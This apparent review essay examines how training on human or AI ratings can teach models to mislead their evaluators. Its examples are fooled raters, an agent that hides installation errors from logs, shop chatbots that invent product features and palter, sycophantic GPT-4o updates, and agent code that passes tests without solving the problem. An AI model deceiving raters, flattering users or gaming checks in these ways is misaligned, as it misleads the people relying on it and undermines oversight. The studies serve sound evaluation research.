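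The researchers reply that common training software also shortens inputs. They agree that the leading AI companies may be able to afford long inputs, but say that many other companies can't. They defend the missing passages as a way to imitate real raters, who don't have time to check a long article.

A reader objected in the comments that the paper had described its setup as standard and innocuous, not as a model-organism study, and that other researchers had cited it as a natural example of misalignment. The objection is fair. A developer who learned that the reward model was judging answers about documents it had never seen would probably treat that as a bug.

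The argument about hurried raters is stronger, since people often approve answers without opening the sources. But the raters in this experiment had the passage, and three minutes is enough to look for one suspicious quotation. The reward model could not do even that. The raters' lack of time also doesn't explain why the model writing the answers should see only a tenth of the story. The researchers justify that only by arguing that companies with less computing power shorten inputs too. Even those companies would have reason to avoid training on questions that the model usually can't answer from what it sees.

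### What survives in each task

The human measurements are still valid. Raters accepted many more wrong outputs from these models after training than before, even though they tried about as hard to catch them. The dispute is about whether ordinary preference training would have produced such models.

For the reading task with the general reward, there is now little reason to think that RLHF taught the model to mislead raters. This was the only case that used ordinary preference data, and in the corrected run the model learned to answer much better. It may still have become more persuasive when wrong. Suppose its false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment. Before training, 51% of its answers were wrong, so raters would have accepted a wrong answer in about 24% of all cases ($0.51 \times 0.467$). After training,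 28% were wrong, so they would have done so in about 20% ($0.28 \times 0.702$). Raters would accept more errors after training than before only if the false positive rate exceeded 85%. A user could be better off overall even if each remaining error were harder to catch.

Nobody has rerun the experiment with the task-specific reward, but the same doubts apply. If anything, they are stronger, because this reward model had to learn, without seeing the stories, which answers people judged correct.

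The programming result withstands the criticism best. Chandna and colleagues write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if the shortened inputs and outputs explained most of it. The control also supports the result, assuming the same length limits applied, because those limits did not have a comparable effect when the reward required a program to pass every test. The less readable code is direct evidence of extra work for users, since anyone maintaining a program must first understand it.

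But the programming experiment used no human ratings in training, so it is not evidence about RLHF in the usual sense. It shows that when developers optimize a model against a shallow check like the ones raters make, more of its wrong programs can get past raters and its code can become harder to read. Developers who include thorough tests in the reward should see less of this. The experiment also used one small model and ten raters, and its tasks were self-contained puzzles rather than changes to a real code base.

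### Feedback from annotators and from users

The critics, Chandna and colleagues, agree that optimizing for human feedback clearly creates incentives to mislead people, and that this has already happened in deployed products. But they attribute those cases to training on feedback from users, which they distinguish from the annotator feedback in standard RLHF.

Annotators are raters who work for the developer, which can give them source documents, instructions and more time, and can check their work against known answers. User feedback comes from people using the product, for instance through a thumbs-up button. Users know better than an annotator what they wanted, but the developer can't make them check an answer before they rate it. They may also reward an answer for agreeing with them.

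A model trained on user feedback therefore has more opportunity to gain from pleasing or misleading people, and evidence about one kind of feedback doesn't necessarily apply to the other. Chatbot Arena falls in between because its visitors, like Search Arena's, ask their own questions but needn't rely on the answers. Wen and colleagues note that companies use such crowdsourced votes to evaluate, train and advertise models, although the voters are often untrained and may spend only a minute on a judgment.

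### Later experiments with AI judges

No one appears to have repeated the human study with the training faults corrected, and other kinds of experiment can't replace it. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, including Fluri, argue in *Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence, that a claim about misleading humans typically requires some validation with humans and shouldn't rest on AI judges alone. The corrected run doesn't meet this standard either.

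The closest later study, Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), uses AI judges. Zhou had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer grade-school math problems and judge its own answers without access to the solutions. Zhou then trained it to favor the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first.

The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed. The false positive rate also rose for judges not used in the training, from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model. In a full repeat with Gemma as both answerer and judge, acceptance rose in only three of five runs.

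Zhou also works out how large the gap between acceptance and accuracy can get. If $a$ is the model's accuracy, $m$ the judge's false positive rate and $n$ the share of right answers that the judge rejects, then the judge accepts $a(1-n) + (1-a)m$ of all answers. Subtracting the accuracy gives

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)m - an \leq 1-a$$

The gap between a model's apparent and actual accuracy can't exceed its share of wrong answers. The gap can be as large as 80 points for a model that is right 20% of the time, but at most 16 points for one that is right 84% of the time. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, its accuracy was about 84% before training, and the gap after training was under 9 points.

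The same arithmetic applies to human raters, and it fits the dispute over the reading task. A model that sees a tenth of the story and is right half the time can gain up to 50 points by persuading raters, while a model with 72% accuracy can gain at most 28. If this carries over to people, preference training is most likely to produce misleading answers on tasks the model can't yet do well, and a result from a model that can't read the whole story is weak evidence about one that can.

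Zhou also tried to make the judge more careful. When told to recompute the answer and reject anything doubtful, the judge still accepted 72% of the trained model's wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before considering the model's, it accepted only 1.2%. This worked because the judge could solve 93% of the problems itself. A human rater could take the same precaution, but would have to do the whole task first, and few have time to do that in three minutes.

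## Shopping advice rated before and after its results are known

The raters who judged the reading answers and programs had little time, but they could search the passage or run the code. In other cases, more time would not help. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a chatbot's summary of a web search may not have seen the source pages, and someone who rates a shopping recommendation in the chat window hasn't received the product yet.

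### When raters see only part of what a system did

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives mathematically what RLHF learns from such ratings. It assumes a fairly sensible rater, who uses the visible part to form a belief about what the system did and usually prefers the option that looks better under that belief. With enough comparisons, training then maximizes how good the system's behavior looks on average, $J_{\text{obs}}$, instead of how good it is, $J$.

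In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads only the log. The agent can run the installation in a way that keeps error messages out of the log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failure the user can see is worth –5, a hidden failure –6, and not attempting the installation 0. Suppose also that a rater who finds no error message thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the agent never tried. The rater then values the result at –1.2 on average. Hiding the error raises the rater's estimate from –5 to –1.2, although it lowers the actual value from –5 to –6. It stops improving the estimate only if the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 83%.

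Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They measure how much the rater overestimates the system's behavior on average, $\bar{E}^+$, and how much the rater underestimates it on average, $\bar{E}^-$. A system shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher $\bar{E}^+$ than the truly best system and also looks better to the rater than that system does.

Overjustification means accepting a worse result so that the rater underestimates the agent's work less. In another example, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log, so a suspicious rater may assume the agent did nothing. The agent can turn on detailed logging to prove it did the work, but the user then gets a long log they would rather not see.

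Lang and colleagues prove that if the best-looking system isn't truly the best, and the truly best system isn't the best-looking, then the best-looking one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is that

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

Switching from the truly best system to the best-looking one raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the difference $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ grows. That can happen only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. It doesn't establish how large either effect will be.

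Both failures can leave work to the user. Deceptive inflation makes wrong outputs more likely to pass, which raises the false positive rate $m$ in the cost formula. Overjustification adds material to read, which can raise the checking time $t$.

Developers could correct for the problem if they knew what raters believe about the parts hidden from them. In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best action, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three (once by luck, according to Lang and colleagues). But those beliefs are hard to know. A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), offers a guarantee only if the developer's model of the rater covers the rater's true beliefs.

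A rater who knew exactly how a system tends to behave, and reasoned perfectly, would not be fooled on average. People might learn how a system behaves by using it repeatedly, but apparently only if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. On the first four questions, a helpful version always argued for the right answer, an unhelpful version never did, and a third did so half the time. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they ended up following the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, they followed the helpful one 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, so four wrong answers did not make the assistant less persuasive.

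### A shop where only the chatbot knows the products

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether showing results to raters improves training. A hindsight rating is one that a person, or a model in their place, gives after learning what happened when the user followed an output.

The main experiment simulates a shop with ten kinds of product. A customer chooses between three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot sees the full product table, which leaves some features unspecified. The customer sees at most the prices and has to ask about everything else.

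In one scenario the customer needs a television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture) and wants to pay as little as possible. Option A costs \$1,860 and has 8K. Option B costs \$1,010, and the table doesn't give its resolution. Option C costs \$1,438 and has 8K.

The true reward in this experiment is a utility between –1 and 1. A customer who buys nothing gets 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature gets –1. Otherwise the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. Buying C is therefore worth 1, and buying A is worth 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

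### Foresight and hindsight value

A customer who rates the chatbot before the television arrives has to predict how the purchase will turn out. Liang and colleagues call the utility that the customer expects the foresight value. In simplified notation it is

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}\,[U(s,z)]$$

Here $z$ is the customer's state of mind after the chat, and $s$ is the state of the world, such as whether option B really has 8K. $U(s,z)$ is the utility the customer can expect from acting on $z$ in world $s$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over possible worlds, weighted by the customer's beliefs $b(z)$ about how likely each one is.

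The hindsight value averages the same utility over a different set of probabilities:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}\,[U(s,z)]$$

These probabilities, $w$, come from a world model, in this case a language model that simulates what happens after the customer decides.

Suppose the chatbot has made a customer 95% sure that B has 8K, and the customer buys it. The foresight value is $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-1)$, or $0.90$. If the world model gives B only a 30% chance of having 8K, the hindsight value is $0.30 \times 1 + 0.70 \times (-1)$, or $-0.40$. A more persuasive chatbot could raise the customer's 95% but not the world model's 30%, as long as developers keep the chat out of the world model's prompt.

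For this reason, Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate world model gives the chatbot no incentive to distort the customer's expectations. But an inaccurate model can still reward bad advice. If it wrongly predicts that B has 8K, the chatbot gains by selling B.

### Training on a simulated customer's preferences

The researchers trained two small chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the results and acted as the judge. In each scenario, the larger model talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy from each, and chose the store whose service it judged more satisfactory.

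In the version that Liang and colleagues call RLHF, the judge chose before learning any results. With partial hindsight, it chose after learning how its purchase had turned out, for example whether the television had 8K. With "oracle" hindsight, it chose after learning all the hidden information. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons.

The researchers trained the chatbot on these preferences in two ways: PPO with a reward model, as in the reading experiment, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO adjusts the chatbot to make preferred answers more likely, relative to rejected ones, than they were before training. The analysis by Lang and colleagues also applies to DPO, so leaving out the reward model doesn't remove the problem.

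These are the results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction ratings converted to the same –1 to 1 scale as utility:

| Training method | When the judge chose | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Before the result | 0.97 | –0.71 |
| PPO | After the result | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Before the result | 0.95 | –0.51 |
| DPO | After the result | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate preferences produced nearly perfect ratings, but the resulting purchases were, on average, much worse than buying nothing. When Llama-2-7B itself replaced the larger model as the world model, PPO with hindsight still reached a utility of 0.12. The pattern was similar for simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice.

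In the television scenario, the chatbot trained on immediate preferences told the customer that option B was the cheapest television with 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly recommended option C. In another scenario, the first chatbot claimed that options A and C both had 8K when neither did, while the second said that none of the options had it.

As in the programming experiment, the training used no human ratings. Liang and colleagues compared the judge with 30 people in each of ten scenarios. Its choice of the better store always matched the majority's, and its shopping decisions matched people's 95% of the time. This is reassuring for these simple choices, but ten scenarios are a small sample.

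Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up using the same shop, measured how training on immediate preferences changed the chatbot's claims. They rewrote 1,200 scenarios in three ways, so that the cheapest product had the requested feature, lacked it, or had no information about it. Llama-3-8B then claimed that the product had the feature this often:

| Product table | Before training | After training |
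|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Because the three versions were equally common, these figures also give the share of "yes" answers that the product table supported, which fell from 73% to 39%. Before training, a customer could put some trust in a "yes", but afterwards most were unfounded and each would have needed checking. This is direct evidence that training on ratings can increase the need for verification, at least when the judge cannot check the answers and rates a false "yes" highly.

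The researchers also estimated the model's "beliefs" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These probabilities changed less than the model's claims did, so a loss of factual knowledge does not fully explain the change in its claims.

The follow-up also examined paltering, or misleading someone with literally true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering lowered a customer's utility by about 0.49 before training and 0.89 after. It is especially hard to check for because someone who verifies each statement will find nothing false. However, an AI judge labeled these cases, and people who applied the same labels agreed with each other only slightly. On a test with 100 assistant roles outside the shop, four kinds of misleading or empty language rose by only about 8–10%, compared with 27–58% in the shop.

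### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 participants. Both were trained with DPO, one on immediate preferences and the other on partial hindsight. Each participant went through one of ten shopping scenarios, and ten people used each chatbot in every scenario.

Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a list of products with hidden features. They could ask the chatbot about the feature or the price, or make their decision. The chatbot gave prewritten replies. After deciding, participants rated their satisfaction with the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

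| | Trained on immediate preferences (RLHF) | Trained with hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | –0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings differ by only 0.05 points, while individual ratings typically varied by about a point. A developer who saw only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot and might have released the first. Once the results were known, the first chatbot's rating fell by more than a point, while the second's hardly changed. Immediate ratings also had a significant positive correlation with true utility for the second, truthful chatbot, but no significant correlation for the first.

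The people in this study had no product page or independent review, so they could only ask the chatbot and had no way to check its answers. The study therefore shows what happens when checking is impossible. Wen and colleagues' readers, by contrast, had the evidence in front of them and still missed the errors. A real shopper is usually somewhere in between, able to look up a television's resolution but not how long it will last.

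The study also didn't include the original model, before preference training. It compared two kinds of training, and the evidence that training on immediate preferences made the chatbot worse than the original comes from the simulations.

The conditions were also simple. Participants didn't spend their own money, the median participant finished in under five minutes, and whether a purchase was good depended on a single feature. The study used only ten scenarios with prewritten replies, so the results depend on a small number of conversations, no matter how many people read them.

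### What a hindsight rating counts

The customers in the shop couldn't check the chatbot's claims, so in the cost formula their checking time $t$ is 0 and the false positive rate $m$ is 1. The formula then reduces to $pL$, the chance that the advice is wrong times the loss if it is. Immediate ratings leave out this expected loss because the loss hasn't happened yet. Hindsight ratings include it, since customers give lower ratings when they learn they bought the wrong product. Over many purchases, hindsight ratings reflect both how often the chatbot is wrong and how much its errors matter, without anyone having to time a check.

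But a hindsight rating can leave out labor that ends in a good result. Suppose a customer doubts the claim about option B, spends 40 minutes on manufacturers' websites and buys option C. The utility is 1, the same as if the chatbot had recommended C immediately. A judge who learns only that the customer is happy with C may credit the chatbot for a good purchase that resulted from the customer's own research. Real customers might remember the 40 minutes and lower their rating, but the utility scale doesn't include that time. Rewards based on users' edits or checking time are meant to count this work directly.

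The rating also depends on which results people learn. In a scenario that Liang and colleagues present as a failure, the customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost \$950 and B cost \$770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight described A as the only suitable option, so the customer bought it. Since its racks were adjustable, the customer had no reason, under partial hindsight, to complain about paying \$180 too much. Similarly, people in the human study who bought nothing learned nothing further, so they couldn't use their second rating to penalize a chatbot for talking them out of a good purchase.

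Oracle hindsight would reveal the cheaper dishwasher, but real buyers rarely learn that much about products they didn't choose.

### Newer models and slower results

Llama-2 and Llama-3 are several generations old, and newer models make fewer obvious mistakes with product information. *CARTBench* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models real shopping requests, product records and instructions to support their claims. GPT-6.1-Sol passed 95.9% of the checks on basic requirements, which include factual support, and Claude Opus 5 passed 89.0%. Most of the ten models' remaining failures were claims that the product records didn't support, or unjustified assurances that a product would suit the customer. Dai and colleagues didn't measure what happened after a purchase, or whether preference training caused these failures. Their results suggest that unsupported claims persist in much better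 models, but don't show that training on immediate ratings would make a newer chatbot as unreliable as it made Llama-3-8B.

Using hindsight more widely would require believable simulations of people and of what happens to them. Shopping for one required feature is an easy case, because the product table contains the answer. *UserArena* (2026) sets a harder standard for simulated shoppers by comparing them with real users on their next decision, their behavior over a long session and how the session ends. A simulated shopper could pass the first comparison and still fail the others.

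Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for processes with many stages. They prove that hindsight ratings approach ideal ones as the simulated period grows, assuming that people give later results less and less weight. But the simulation has to run long enough to reach the point where an error matters. If a program fails a year later when another team changes it, the simulation has to include both the other team's change and the failure.

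Developers could wait for real results instead, but that can take weeks. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 participants, some of whom discussed a personal matter such as their health with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Of these, 75% reported following its advice, but the researchers found no lasting benefit to well-being two to three weeks later. Such a result is also difficult to use as a reward, because a person's well-being depends on far more than one conversation.

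For some tasks, developers can avoid waiting for results by using events that are already over. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training a model on predictions about past events, with all information from after the prediction date removed from the input. The reward comes from what happened, so it doesn't depend on a rater's or world model's estimate. This works for questions with a recorded answer, but most chatbot requests don't have one.

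Companies already have feedback from real users, but most of it arrives before those users know how the advice turned out. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flattering. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Tests with a small number of users had looked good because those users liked the model. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

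Long-term satisfaction is closer to a hindsight rating, but it reflects errors only if users discover them. A customer who never learns that a cheaper dishwasher had the same racks may stay satisfied for years.

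## Open-source programming: time spent checking and code that maintainers would not merge

A satisfied user may also have spent time checking the AI's output, which ratings don't measure. Programming is a good place to measure that time because researchers can record people's screens as they work. In open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, researchers can also see which changes a project accepts.

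### Labeling what programmers do

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied how 21 people at Microsoft used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Copilot then showed a suggestion in grey whenever the programmer paused, and the programmer could press a key to accept it.

Copilot's logs recorded when a suggestion appeared and whether the programmer accepted it, but they didn't show whether the programmer was checking the suggestion or ignoring it and thinking about what to write next. The researchers therefore gave each participant a task of up to 20 minutes and asked them to label a recording of their own session immediately afterwards. A tool split the recording at each logged event, and participants chose one of 12 labels for each segment, such as writing new code, waiting for a suggestion or verifying one.

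Verifying suggestions took up 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity. Writing new code took 14.1%. Verifying and editing suggestions together took 34.3%.

One label covered accepting a suggestion while intending to check it later. Programmers did this 61 times, for example because a suggestion only made sense together with lines Copilot had not yet written. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. They accepted them after about 3 seconds on average, but checking took about 15 seconds on average when the researchers included checks after acceptance.

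A company that counts accepted suggestions may record a success before anyone has checked the code. Mozannar and colleagues recommend counting the suggestions that are still in the code after a set time, such as ten minutes, which is a simple kind of hindsight rating.

These percentages are now mainly of historical interest because Copilot in August 2022 completed code as people typed, while current agents write whole changes on their own. Eleven of the participants had never used Copilot, and nobody did the tasks without it, so the study can't show whether the checking was worth the time. Still, 17 of the 21 participants agreed that Copilot had helped them finish faster.

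### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) compared programming tasks done with and without AI. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had contributed to their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and a simulated coin flip decided for nearly every task whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

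The developers predicted the effect of AI before each task and estimated it again at the end of the study. The researchers also asked outside experts for predictions.

| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | –39% |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | –38% |
| Developers' prediction | –24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | –20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would thus take 119 minutes with it, while the developers believed it took about 80. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the effect may have been small, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving the developers believed they had made.

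This is a problem for hindsight ratings. The shoppers lowered their ratings after a bad purchase, but the developers still believed that AI had saved them time even after they knew how their work had turned out. If they had rated the AI on time saved, even a hindsight rating would have been wrong. Some may have valued it for other reasons, since 69% kept using Cursor after the study and several said the work felt like less effort.

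### Reading, cleaning up and waiting

METR also paid people to label screen recordings, noting what the developer was doing to within about ten seconds. The usable recordings covered 74 tasks and 84 hours. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. Instead, they spent time prompting the AI, waiting for its output and reviewing it, and their screens were idle somewhat more often.

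On the 44 recorded tasks that allowed AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. In a 119-minute task, that is about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and 5 minutes of waiting. These figures alone don't explain the slowdown, because AI also reduced the share of time spent on other activities.

The 9% probably leaves out some checking. The labelers had a separate category for running tests, which would include tests of AI-written code. The figure is also an average over all 44 tasks, and developers used no AI on about a sixth of them.

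We can't conclude that checking fell from 34.3% in 2022 to 9% in 2025, because the two studies measured it differently. Mozannar and colleagues studied short assigned tasks and had participants label their own thoughts, while METR's labelers could see only what was on the screen.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs in Cursor. Rejected outputs also take time to check, so a developer who spends two minutes checking each output and keeps 44% of them spends about four and a half minutes checking for each one kept ($2/0.44$). One participant spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then reverted all the changes and wrote the code by hand.

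Developers also had to check and edit the AI code they accepted. In a survey at the end of the study, 75% said they read every line of AI code they used, all said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often made major changes. Part of this work was fitting the code into the project. Developers said the models lacked unwritten knowledge about the project, such as where an edit belongs or which odd-looking line is there for compatibility with older versions. There is moderate evidence that AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best.

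Little of this labor was visible in the finished work. Developers submitted their code as pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone else reviews before merging. The pull requests were of similar quality with and without AI. After review, developers spent an average of 15 minutes on revisions when AI was allowed and 9 minutes when it wasn't, a difference that was not statistically significant.

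The participants knew their projects unusually well, and those projects were large and old, with strict quality standards. Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing from this setting, and think AI may well have sped up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

### Why the next experiment gave no clear answer

METR (2026) has since described a second experiment, which it started in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

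METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers refused to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from \$150 to \$50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks makes the measured speedup too small.

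The second problem was that developers had started working on other things while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. If an agent writes code for 40 minutes while the developer answers email, and the developer then reviews the code for 15 minutes, the task could count as 15 minutes of work or 55. Checking can also make up most of the time a person spends on a task done this way, even if AI has made the task much faster overall.

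METR concludes from conversations with participants that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It treats its estimate as a likely lower bound, but calls the data very weak evidence about the size of the change. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, analyzed the published data and found a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The speedup rose to 20% when TFD assumed that half of the sample was missing and that AI would have helped more with the missing half, but TFD deliberately chose those assumptions to favor a high figure.

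More recent measurements point to larger gains. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave everyone the same task, so participants couldn't withhold tasks from the study. They had eight active working hours to make a model-training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. However, nobody worked without AI, and a script's speed is much easier to check than most code.

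Epoch AI, a research group, analyzed the work of 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. AI judges estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken an engineer without AI. The share of working days with output estimated at more than 24 hours of unaided work rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. Epoch AI regards the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different. The estimates also exclude reviewers' time, although more code gives colleagues more to review.

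### What maintainers would merge

Time studies measure the work users do with AI output. Researchers can also assess how much work an output still needs by asking the people who would have to maintain it to review it. In a March 2026 METR study, four maintainers, who look after open-source projects and decide which changes to accept, reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. Its automated grader runs tests on the agent's code and counts the problem as solved if the code passes. METR took solutions by five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Most of the solutions it gave the maintainers had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. METR asked them to decide whether to merge it as they normally would,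 but not to reject a change for lacking its own tests.

Maintainers can disagree about what good code is, so they would reject some changes no matter who wrote them. To allow for this, METR also had them review 47 changes by human developers that the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted only 68%, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model would then score 100% if the maintainers accepted its changes as often as the human ones.

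Suppose a model passes the tests on 58 of 100 problems and maintainers would merge 23 of its solutions, a gap of 35 points. The adjustment raises the merge rate to $23/0.68$, or about 34%, and narrows the gap to 24 points. These gaps are close to the study's averages of 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. According to METR's summary, maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass the tests, even allowing for disagreements among maintainers.

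The size of the gap depends on the acceptance rate for those 47 human changes, and METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in that rate. With so few changes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. In the example, the adjusted gap would then be between 16 and 30 points, rather than exactly 24, which is still substantial.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting code that had passed the tests:

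- It didn't solve the problem, or had bugs.
- It broke other code.
- It was poor in quality, for example too long or out of line with the project's standards.

The first two are errors that the tests missed, so they raise the false positive rate $m$ of anyone who relies on the tests. Poor quality mostly creates integration work, because the code works but somebody has to rewrite it to suit the project.

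The mix of reasons for failure changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which its code passed without solving the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, the code for many problems went from failing the tests to failing only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than Anthropic's models.

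METR stresses that the agents had one attempt and no chance to revise. A human developer usually gets comments from the reviewer, fixes the code and submits it again. METR thinks that better prompts or a round of feedback could solve many of the quality problems, and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. But the first attempt still creates verification labor, because somebody has to read it and write the comments. The study didn't measure how long it would take to get from a first attempt to a merged change.

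### How long repairs would take

METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller study, does give an estimate. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the projects in the randomized trial. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged none ready to merge.

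They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring a pull request up to standard. The average was 26 minutes for the four that had passed all the tests, about a third of the time the whole task had taken by hand. These two averages imply about 48 minutes for the eleven that had failed.

All four pull requests that passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had missing or substandard documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other faults, such as being verbose or hard to maintain. METR's reviewers found that the main function was wrong in one of the four, even though it had passed the tests.

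One task asked for a function that cuts text into pieces without splitting an emoji in two. The agent's version counts the characters by adding one to the number of breaks between them, then includes a special rule for a count of zero. The count can never be zero, so the rule does nothing. It would not make any test fail, but a careful maintainer has to stop and work out that it is unnecessary.

The repair times are rough guesses by people who don't maintain the projects and who compared the agent's code with the human solution. They exclude the time a maintainer would need to read the code and find its faults. Even so, if a task takes 78 minutes without AI and a successful attempt needs 26 minutes of repairs, that leaves up to 52 minutes for reading, prompting and waiting before using AI takes longer.

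METR suggests that these unfinished parts help explain why AI slowed developers down in the trial. However, the two projects have hundreds of contributors and need thorough tests and documentation, most of which a small private project may not need.

### Evidence from later in 2026

The newest model whose code METR's maintainers reviewed was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is more than a year old. Models have since become much better at programming, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that their abilities are getting harder to measure. The 24-point gap may have narrowed, but there seems to be no comparable review of the latest models.

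The nearest substitute is a benchmark designed to grade code by maintainers' standards. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 maintainers defined "mergeable" for their own projects, spending about 40 hours on each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a submission earns points on a weighted list of criteria, but gets zero if it fails any criterion that would block a merge. Cognition reports that the benchmark's false positive rate, the share of bad solutions its grader accepts, is 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, another programming benchmark. When Cognition launched FrontierCode, even the most capable models struggled with it. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it isn't neutral, but its result fits METR's.

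Maintainers also sometimes merge code that doesn't do what it was meant to do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes that coding agents wrote to make software faster. Of 30 merged changes, 18 delivered the improvement, while 9 made no significant difference or made things worse. Many of the changes came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases these tests also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them did not show that the software had become faster. If the same is true of other kinds of change, even METR's merge rates overstate how much AI code is finished.

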